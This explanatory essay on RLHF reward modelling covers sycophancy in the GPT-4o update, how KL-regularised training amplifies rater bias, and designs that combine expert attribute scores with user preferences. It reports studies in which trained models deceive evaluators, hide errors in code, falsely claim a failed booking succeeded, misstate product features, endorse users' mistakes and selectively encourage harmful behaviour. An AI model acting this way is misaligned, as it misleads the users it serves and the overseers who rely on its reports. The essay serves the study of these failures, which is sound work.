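The thumbs ratings may not have caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought each may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with the others. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

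OpenAI published no figures on any of this. To separate the causes, it would have had to train versions of the model that differed only in the weight on thumbs ratings and measure the sycophancy of each. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as already used in training, while its second calls the reward based on them an addition.

The case is also limited evidence that experts judge models better than users do. The testers noticed a change but didn't identify the fault, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If they often do, their warning about this update carried little information.

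### How training magnifies a bias

A mild preference among raters can produce an extreme model because of how the training works. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual goal, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance between the trained model and the starting model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the starting model to give an answer, averaged over the trained model's answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given distance. InstructGPT's training used a penalty of this kind.

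The model that does best on this goal, the reward optimum, gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, r(x,y) is the answer's score, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and faster when β is small.

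If there are only two answers, A and B, and the starting model gives them equally often, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/β))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the scores divided by β. When β is 1, the trained model gives A exactly as often as raters choose it. When β is 0.1, a gap of 0.5 has the effect of a gap of 5.

Suppose a question has two answers, one accurate and cautious, the other wrong and assertive. Unbiased raters give the accurate answer an advantage of 1, so they choose it 73% of the time. If raters also like an assertive tone, as crowd raters seem to, and this is worth 1.5 to the wrong answer, the accurate answer's advantage becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and raters choose it 38% of the time.

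Compare this with unbiased raters who are careless, so that 20% of their labels flip at random. They choose the accurate answer 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.57. The table gives the share of the time that the raters choose the accurate answer and the trained model gives it:

| Labels | Raters | Model, β = 0.5 | Model, β = 0.2 | Model, β = 0.1 |
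|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, no flips | 73% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| No bias, 20% flipped | 64% | 76% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Bias, no flips | 38% | 27% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Bias, 20% flipped | 43% | 36% | 19% | 5% |

Random flips narrow the gap but leave the accurate answer ahead, and a small β more than compensates. The bias puts the wrong answer ahead, so a small β makes the model worse. At β = 0.1 the model almost never gives the accurate answer, even though more than a third of the raters' choices favoured it.

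A bias of 0.5 would have left the accurate answer scoring higher, and at β = 0.1 the model would have given it 99% of the time. Bias changes which answer scores higher only when it outweighs the advantage raters see in the accurate one. If raters can't spot an error, they see no advantage, and even a slight bias is enough to make the inaccurate answer score higher.

Real training only approximates these percentages, and only when there are enough labels to measure the gap accurately. With the careless raters, the chance that most of the labels favour the wrong answer is 17% for 11 comparisons and about 0.2% for 101.

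Experiments support the claim that reward models can tolerate random errors in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels with random ones. The reward model scored 80% on a standard test with a quarter of its labels random, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters, and 53%, close to guessing, with all of them random. But errors in real data are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a reward model may learn least about the prompts for which people most need a good answer.

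Shared errors are another matter, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably absorb them.

Some reward models reward agreement with a user's mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

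The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which is another way of optimizing for reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common where the scores favoured agreement and rarer where they favoured correction. A reward model that is right on most prompts can therefore make a language model worse on the others.

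Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when prompt writers judge the answers to their own prompts, because they may hold the mistaken beliefs expressed in them. Thumbs ratings always come from the prompt writer. The conjecture is one answer to Schulman's question about whether prompt writers should be the judges, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

### Learning to convince people

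Before the GPT-4o update, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one task, the model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote short programs.

The researchers trained small models with three rewards. For the questions, they trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena users' votes and another on judgments that people had made of similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

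New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to the questions. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. They earned more when their judgments were correct.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
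|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' true accuracy barely changed. In the middle row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, and their error rate rose by much more than their approval rate. If accuracy stayed about the same, they must have rejected more correct answers as well as approving more wrong ones.

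The trained models had become better at hiding their mistakes. When answering questions, they invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves mid-argument. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

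Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The training method isn't the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

These results make it harder to separate noise from bias. An evaluator who checks a program with two simple tests will miss some errors, and before training those misses may look random. Once a model learns which errors get through, it makes more of them, and the misses consistently raise its ratings. Raters who make few mistakes on ordinary answers may therefore do worse on answers from a model trained to please them.

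The study doesn't show whether experts would be misled less often, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or the time they had. The passages needed no specialist knowledge, and people without a time limit had established the right answers, so more time might have been enough for the evaluators to judge correctly. Wen and colleagues also asked evaluators only whether each answer was correct, and they suggest testing whether evaluators who give more detailed feedback are harder to mislead.

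### Changing only the weight on approval

Meta has run an experiment closer to the one missing from OpenAI's accounts. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on a reward for user approval. The reward came from a model trained to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on an answer, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Its weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

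In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the middle weight on hearts got 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight, and the version with the highest weight got 28% more. Because hearts are rare, the larger increase is only about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When pushed too far, the training produced models that ended their messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts.

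Helpfulness and safety scores both fell when the researchers added the new reward, although the paper's summary says they held up. Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, while safety fell by similar amounts at both weights. The reward conflicts with safety partly because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding approval changes a model's manner. The researchers didn't measure sycophancy or factual accuracy, and the results may not apply to GPT-4o.

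Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to study worse outcomes. In one scenario, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users knew what they had asked for but couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

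In another scenario, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no increase, so adding such tests, as OpenAI promised, may not be enough. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

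The users in these experiments were language models that the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real users would give similar feedback. This is plausible, but their experiments can't confirm it.

### The case for user ratings, and what filtering can fix

Developers still have good reasons to want users' ratings. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that people now ask about so many subjects that hired raters often won't know the topic, whereas users can judge whether an answer met their need. Users also supply far more ratings than a company could afford to buy. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave a larger share of hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The ratings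 may therefore reflect more than momentary pleasure, though users may also return because the model flatters them.

The drawback that Cai and Li address is carelessness. A company can't easily slip test questions into someone's conversation, as it can with hired raters. Cai and Li suggest showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then tracking how often each user picks the stronger model:

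P(picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (chooses at random) to 1 (always judges carefully). If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user who chooses at random about 25 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then uses that to estimate each user's attentiveness. The developer then drops the least attentive users.

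Cai and Li tried this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. They trained a model on those users' choices and compared its answers from before and after training. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the prompts and the mix of users. In one case it rose from 63% to 67%. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because μ is then 0.5 and attentive users can't be told apart from random clickers.

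The simulation did not include any bias that users share. It used an existing reward model to generate the attentive users' choices, which counted as correct by definition, and decided every other choice by coin toss. It therefore left out the possibility that real users pay attention and still prefer the wrong answer.

Suppose the stronger model also sounds more assertive. Users swayed by its tone pick it 75% of the time, while users who check the facts pick it 55% of the time. If the developer sets μ at 0.75, estimated attentiveness is 1 for the users swayed by tone and (0.55 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 0.2 for the fact-checkers, so the filter would remove the fact-checkers.

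Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. If these experts also checked the facts, μ would be about 0.55 and the filter would keep both groups. The developer could at least notice that many users pick the stronger model far more often than the experts do. This would suggest that users are responding to something the experts don't value, though it wouldn't show who is right.

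Removing only the careless users can also make the trained model worse. Flipping 20% of labels at random has the same effect as deciding 40% of them by coin toss, so the last row of the earlier table describes a mix of biased users and careless users who click at random. At β = 0.1, the model trained on their labels gives the accurate answer 5% of the time. Removing every random label would cut this to 0.7%, because those labels had been diluting the bias.

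## Reward models that combine attribute scores with overall preferences

Filtering out careless users doesn't correct the errors that attentive users miss. Another approach is to build a reward model that combines scores for specific attributes with people's overall preferences, much as preference mapping combines a food panel's descriptions with how much consumers like each food. Researchers have built several such systems, but most get the attribute scores from language models or from the same people who give the preferences.

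### Learning the weights from people's choices

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, came closest to preference mapping. They had a language model score each answer on 13 attributes, such as factuality, readability and level of detail, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. A logistic regression then found the weights that best predicted which of two answers people had chosen:

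P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₄d₁₄)))

Here d is answer A's score on an attribute minus answer B's, and w is the attribute's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that each answer's overall score is a weighted sum of its attribute scores.

To see how the fit works, suppose answers have scores only for accuracy and detail, and users make 100 choices for each of three kinds of pair:

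| Answer A compared with answer B | Times users choose A |
|---|---|
| One point more accurate, equally detailed | 60 |
| Equally accurate, one point more detailed | 70 |
| One point more accurate, one point less detailed | 39 |

Only accuracy differs in the first row, so its weight must be ln(60/40), or 0.41, to reproduce the users' choices. The second row gives detail a weight of ln(70/30), or 0.85. In the third row, these weights put A's score 0.44 below B's, which predicts that users will choose A 39% of the time and matches their actual choices. Real choices never fit this exactly, so the regression finds the weights that minimize the average penalty. With weights of 0.41 and 0.85, about half a point of extra detail makes up for a whole point of lost accuracy, however carefully someone scored the accuracy.

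Go and colleagues publish some of their real weights and scores. In one example, a user asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One answer attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and the other says that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. These are the scores from GPT-3.5 on the three attributes with the largest weights, rescaled so that the average answer gets 0:

| Attribute | Weight | True answer | False answer | Weight × difference |
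|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |

The last column adds up to 0.522, so on these three attributes alone the model predicts that people will choose the true answer 63% of the time. The prediction is this low partly because GPT-3.5 gave the answer with the invented painter an above-average score for factuality. If that answer had scored −2, the same weights would have predicted 72%. More preference data wouldn't correct the score, because the regression determines only how much weight factuality gets.

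To test the method, Go and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt and let each reward model pick one. Claude 2 then compared the pick with an answer chosen at random from the same 16. The table shows how often it preferred the pick, for reward models trained on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a set of preferences from online forums:

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
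| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Attributes scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The bottom two rows use the same language model and the same preferences, so they isolate the effect of breaking the judgement into attributes. The gain is clear on HH-RLHF, but on SHP it is smaller than the margin of error. Go and colleagues list as a limitation that people might have judged the picks differently from Claude 2.

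The method also needs few comparisons because it has only 14 weights to learn. When Go and colleagues trained two copies on separate sets of preferences, the copies scored answers consistently with each other once each had more than about 500 comparisons. Ordinary reward models agreed much less. This shows that the weights are stable, though both copies could still make the same mistake.

As with a food panel, someone has to think of the attributes first, but *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a way to find them automatically. Its attributes did about as well as Go and colleagues' when it used the same number, and better when it used more.

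A single set of weights won't suit every prompt, since safety matters more in a question about mixing household chemicals than in one about spreadsheets. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore made the weights depend on the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attribute scores for an answer. A small network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1. (The "experts" in the title are parts of a neural network.)

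Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while answer B scores 0.5 and 1. If the spreadsheet question gets weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A wins by 0.85 to 0.55. If the chemicals question gets 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by the same margin. A drawback of varying the weights is that nobody can say in general how much safety counts toward ArmoRM's score. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, warns that any single summary of ArmoRM's weights would be misleading.

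Most of the attribute scores also rose with length, and the network couldn't subtract length because its weights can't be negative. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity score from each attribute, chosen so that the corrected scores had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. But this correction lowers the scores of answers that are long because they cover everything, as well as those that are padded.

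ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model it was built from scored 83.6. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attributes, because ArmoRM also had the length correction and further training data. One of its two largest gains was in reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3, and the new data included 80,000 comparisons from a mathematics dataset.

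The data combine ratings from people and GPT-4, so they aren't a clean mix of expert scores and user preferences either. About 200 American annotators rated some of the attributes, and GPT-4 rated others. Roughly a third of the comparisons used to learn the weights came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, whose ratings other researchers had turned into pairs. To that extent, the weights reflect GPT-4's ratings rather than users' priorities.

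### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

A cleaner comparison needs both kinds of label for the same answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected both, using annotators from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The annotators first rated two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Usually at least three people judged each pair.

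The raters' preferences agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones). The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which people were still divided or had no clear preference. This raised kappa to 0.878, but removing disagreements will raise an agreement statistic whether or not the remaining labels are right. The filtering also removes pairs on which people wanted different things.

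The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the ratings and another on the choices. The first is a regression model, which predicts the rating itself. If the annotators gave an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.5, the penalty is the squared error, 0.25. The second is a Bradley-Terry model. In its "scaled" version, the penalty counts double for "better" and triple for "much better", which assumes that people have good reasons for their strong preferences. These are the RewardBench scores:

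| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

To combine the two kinds of label, the researchers trained a model on the helpfulness ratings and then continued training it on the choices. They then used extrapolation, which pushes the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them. The final model scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

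That ranking is now only of historical interest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. Some had passed 95%, and the test contained clues to the right answer, such as formatting that differed between the preferred and rejected answers to mathematics questions. The differences within the table are also small, and with 2,985 test questions, each score has a standard error of about half a point.

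Because the prompts, answers and annotators are the same throughout, the table mainly compares ways of recording and using one group's opinions. It provides no evidence that the specific attributes helped. Training on all five attributes did no better than training on helpfulness alone, and the 94.1 model was trained without the ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity.

Helpfulness ratings are close to an overall judgment, since the difference between two answers' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the annotators' preferences. The preferences seem to add finer distinctions, because annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating. If experts gave the ratings and users gave the preferences, the two would probably overlap less, so each would add more information but also conflict with the other more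 often.

The annotators also made their choices just after rating the attributes. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who first looked for errors gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely. Ordinary users, who don't rate an answer's correctness before reacting to it, might have chosen differently.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then used the reward model that scored 94.1 to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, and its answers on another test grew from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. It also improved on a test that adjusts for length, so longer answers don't explain all of the improvement, but AI judges did all the scoring.

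Nvidia recruited specialists to annotate *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the relevant language to judge non-English answers. They gave only overall preferences with a short reason, so the dataset has no expert attribute scores.

An overall preference can mix an expert's judgment of correctness with their judgment of style. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested reward models on code questions in RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench. A model trained only on software engineers' comparisons was right 65.5% of the time, while one trained only on the science comparisons was right 68.5%. They suggest that this is because they had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas RM-Bench counts only correctness. Separate scores for correctness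 and style would have let a developer use whichever was relevant.

Using specialists didn't prevent a preference for length. The reward model trained on all the English comparisons scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a longer wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on other languages, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Non-specialists made more than half of the English comparisons, and the prompts differed too, so these figures don't show whether specialists or other raters contributed more to the preference for length.

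### Attributes without users' weights

A developer can also use attribute judgements without asking users how much each one matters. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) used experts' error marks to tell a language model how to rewrite an answer. For each of 698 questions, people with degrees in seven fields, including physics, law and history, compared a popular Reddit answer with one by GPT-4. They highlighted errors in five categories, explained them and said which answer they preferred.

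The researchers focused on completeness because they thought missing information was the most serious problem. They trained a model on the experts' marks and explanations to label each sentence complete or incomplete and give a reason. Its labels exactly matched the experts' marks 37% of the time, compared with 24% for the same model without this training. Another model then used this feedback to rewrite the answer.

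Three people compared original and rewritten answers to about 50 questions from each of three datasets. They preferred the rewritten answer 92% of the time on the researchers' own questions, 60% on ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) and 100% on ELI5 (questions from Reddit), an average of about 84%. These results don't show that the experts' marks were responsible for the improvement, because feedback from any capable model might have improved the answers as much.

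An automatic error detector, TIGERScore, gives a better comparison. It found errors in these shares of answers:

| Feedback given to the rewriting model | Own questions | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 19.6% | 34.8% | 22.9% |
| The experts' own marks | 2.6% | – | – |
| A general request for a more complete and accurate answer | 1.3% | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Feedback from the trained model | 0.7% | 16.6% | 3.8% |

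Most of the improvement came from simply asking for a better answer. The trained feedback reduced errors on ASQA and ELI5 by about two more percentage points, well beyond the variation between runs. Sachdeva and colleagues also report that it worked better than the experts' own marks. However, the figures in the first column correspond to 4, 2 and 1 flawed answers out of 153 (51 answers rewritten three times), too few to rank the three methods.

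They also tried training the rewriting model on the experts' overall preferences. Early results looked promising, but in the end this model did no better than the one without the preferences.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) replaced weights with a fixed order of priority. Four language models answered 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using ten retrieved passages for each question. In half of the cases, the researchers had removed the passage with the answer, so a good model would decline to answer.

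An AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer on four attributes. When the passages do contain the answer, the rule compares two responses in this order and stops at the first difference:

1. Did the model attempt an answer?
2. Do the passages support what it says?
3. Is the answer correct?
4. Is it complete?

An answer that the passages fully support therefore beats one that they only partly support, even if the second is more complete. With weights, a large enough advantage in completeness could reverse that result. The fixed order prevents this, which may be what a court or law firm wants. It can also produce odd rankings, since a fully supported answer with the wrong legal conclusion beats a partly supported one with the right conclusion. The researchers chose the order themselves and acknowledge that other rules might balance the attributes differently.

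The rule produced 1,220 pairs of better and worse answers, but training on them barely helped at first. One model, Ministral-8B, picked the better answer in 59.3% of test pairs before training and 61.9% afterwards. When the researchers rewrote the training answers so that better and worse ones had similar lengths, its accuracy reached 81.8%. Refusals are usually short and complete answers long, so differences in length had interfered with the training even though length was not part of the rule.

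These figures measure how well a reward model reproduces the rule. Franzone and colleagues left it to future work to have legal experts check the labels and to test whether the reward models improve legal answers.

### Changing who scores the attributes

The systems differ in where each kind of label came from:

| System | Attribute judgements | Overall preferences | How the system uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
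| Compositional preference models | Language models | Existing preference datasets | Fits one set of weights |
| ArmoRM | Annotators and AI models | Existing datasets, partly converted from ratings | Fits weights that depend on the prompt |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Hired annotators | The same annotators | Trains on helpfulness ratings, then on choices |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | None | Specialists and other annotators | Trains on choices |
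| HaluQuestQA (Sachdeva and colleagues' dataset) | Domain experts | The same experts | Uses error marks to guide rewriting |
| Legal reward model | An AI judge | None | Applies a fixed order of priority |

None of the six compares experts' and crowd raters' scores for the same attributes while keeping everything else the same. Sachdeva and colleagues varied the source of the feedback, but they compared experts with a model trained on the experts' marks, not with crowd raters, and they used very few answers. Franzone and colleagues had three other AI judges label the same legal answers. The new labels matched 91.7% of the original preferences and reversed only 1.2%, but AI judges may share blind spots that a lawyer wouldn't have.

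The top two rows of Go and colleagues' win rates are the best evidence that the source of the attribute scores matters. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 scored the same attributes with the same instructions, and the regression used the same human preferences. Replacing Flan-T5 with GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by 7 points on HH-RLHF and 9 on SHP. This suggests that better attribute scores lead to a better reward model. However, the researchers ran the GPT-3.5 version only once, and the gap between a strong and a weak language model may not resemble the gap between a physician and a crowd rater.

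The weights changed with the model that scored the attributes. With Flan-T5, the largest weight on HH-RLHF was 0.420, for an attribute that wasn't among the top three with GPT-3.5. A developer who replaced crowd raters' attribute scores with experts' would therefore need to refit the weights, even if users' preferences hadn't changed.

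## Would dividing the work between experts and users give a better model?

None of the systems built so far takes attribute scores from experts and overall preferences from ordinary users, so the case for the split design is still theoretical. The argument is that experts measure attributes such as accuracy better than users do, while users know best what they want from an answer. A formula that predicts users' preferences from experts' scores should therefore use the more accurate scores and weight each attribute by how much it matters to users.

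The claims about experts and users are each partly true. But even if both were entirely true, it wouldn't follow that dividing the work would give a better model, because users' choices already reflect their mistakes.

### Who measures accuracy best?

Experts have the clearest advantage on narrow questions about facts. When Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy, their experts usually rated a correct short answer above one with major errors, while the crowd did little better than chance. But the psychiatrists who scored mental health answers on broader attributes agreed so poorly that a formula fitted to their scores would depend on which psychiatrists the developer hired.

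For everyday facts, a developer might not need experts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd raters with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker, which searches the web, picks out quotations and gives a verdict, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd raters. In a later round, more practised raters from the same pool reached 82.7% without help, though this may be partly because weaker raters had dropped out. The researchers used verdicts from high-quality human raters as the correct answers, so even this cheaper arrangement needs reliable people to judge the facts.

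### Do users know what they want?

Users know the purpose of their own questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who compared two search-equipped models on their own questions. When three experts judged 100 of these comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement probably comes from purposes that the experts couldn't see.

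But some users may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues point to sixty years of research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. A weight fitted to such choices may reflect whatever happened to stand out on the page.

Even users who know exactly what they want can misjudge whether an answer will get it for them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as shopping assistants on ratings given straight after each conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. Another language model simulated the customers and raters in this training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

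### What the fitted weights would contain

Suppose users care about accuracy and nothing else, but can only go by how accurate an answer seems, and an assertive tone makes it seem more accurate:

perceived accuracy = k × true accuracy + c × assertiveness

Here k measures how well users notice real differences in accuracy, and c measures how far they mistake assertiveness for accuracy. If each point of perceived accuracy is worth w to them, the value they see in an answer is

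w × perceived accuracy = wk × true accuracy + wc × assertiveness

Suppose experts score true accuracy and a trained panel scores assertiveness. If the developer fits weights to the users' choices, accuracy gets a weight of wk and assertiveness gets wc. With the invented values w = 2, k = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the weights are 0.6 and 1.0, so assertiveness gets the larger weight even though users don't care about assertiveness itself.

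If one answer is a point less accurate and a point more assertive than another, it scores 0.4 higher, so users choose it 60% of the time. If they could see true accuracy, they would choose it 12% of the time. A language model trained on these weights with β = 0.1 would give the worse answer 98% of the time if these two were its only options.

If users scored accuracy as well, the regression would give accuracy a weight of 2 and assertiveness a weight of 0. This reward model would score every answer the same as the one built with expert scores, even though its weights look better, because 2 × perceived accuracy equals 0.6 × true accuracy + 1.0 × assertiveness. Bringing in experts leaves the bias in the reward model but moves it from the accuracy scores, where nobody could see it, to a weight that the developer can read.

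In practice the split might do somewhat better than this. An ordinary reward model may learn to recognise assertive wording long before it learns to recognise false claims, because the wording is plain in the text. It may then give true accuracy a weight below 0.6. Expert scores would raise that weight to 0.6, which is still far below 2.

The split also has a practical weakness, because another model has to predict the experts' scores during training, and the language model may learn which errors the predictor misses. The developer must also keep users' preferences from altering the predictor. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes how ArmoRM's developers did this by freezing the part that predicts attributes while they fitted the weights. The two-stage training that Wang and colleagues used for *HelpSteer2-Preference* has no such safeguard, so a predictor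 trained this way on experts' accuracy scores could gradually shift to scoring perceived accuracy.

### The same pattern in real votes

Search Arena's votes show a pattern much like the invented example. In about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether each cited web page supported the claim attached to it. They then added the counts to a Bradley-Terry model of users' votes. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. A language model trained on those weights would be rewarded almost as much for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. The researchers stress that the weights are only correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

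Researchers judging scientific answers seem less impressed by citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. With length, amount of unique content and variety of sources held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges with or studying for doctorates also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The two projects covered different questions and systems, and their regressions held different things constant, so comparing them doesn't establish that people stop rewarding citations once they can check them.

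*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used the same kind of regression on an older preference dataset. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Developers can use readable weights like these to identify likely problems before training starts.

### Telling users before they choose

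One remedy is to show users the experts' findings before asking which answer they prefer. In the formula, this raises k and lowers c. If k rose to 0.8 and c fell to 0.1, the weights would be 1.6 and 0.2, and users would choose the less accurate, more assertive answer 20% of the time instead of 60%.

The best practical argument for the split design is that the developer needs informed choices only to fit the weights. Go and colleagues' 14 weights became fairly stable after about 500 comparisons. An ordinary reward model would need informed choices throughout its training data, and having an expert check every answer before a user sees it would be slow and expensive.

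How the findings are presented affects how people use them. Jain and colleagues showed crowd raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output for 280 sentences on which its confidence was low. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw search results and selected quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made raters less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

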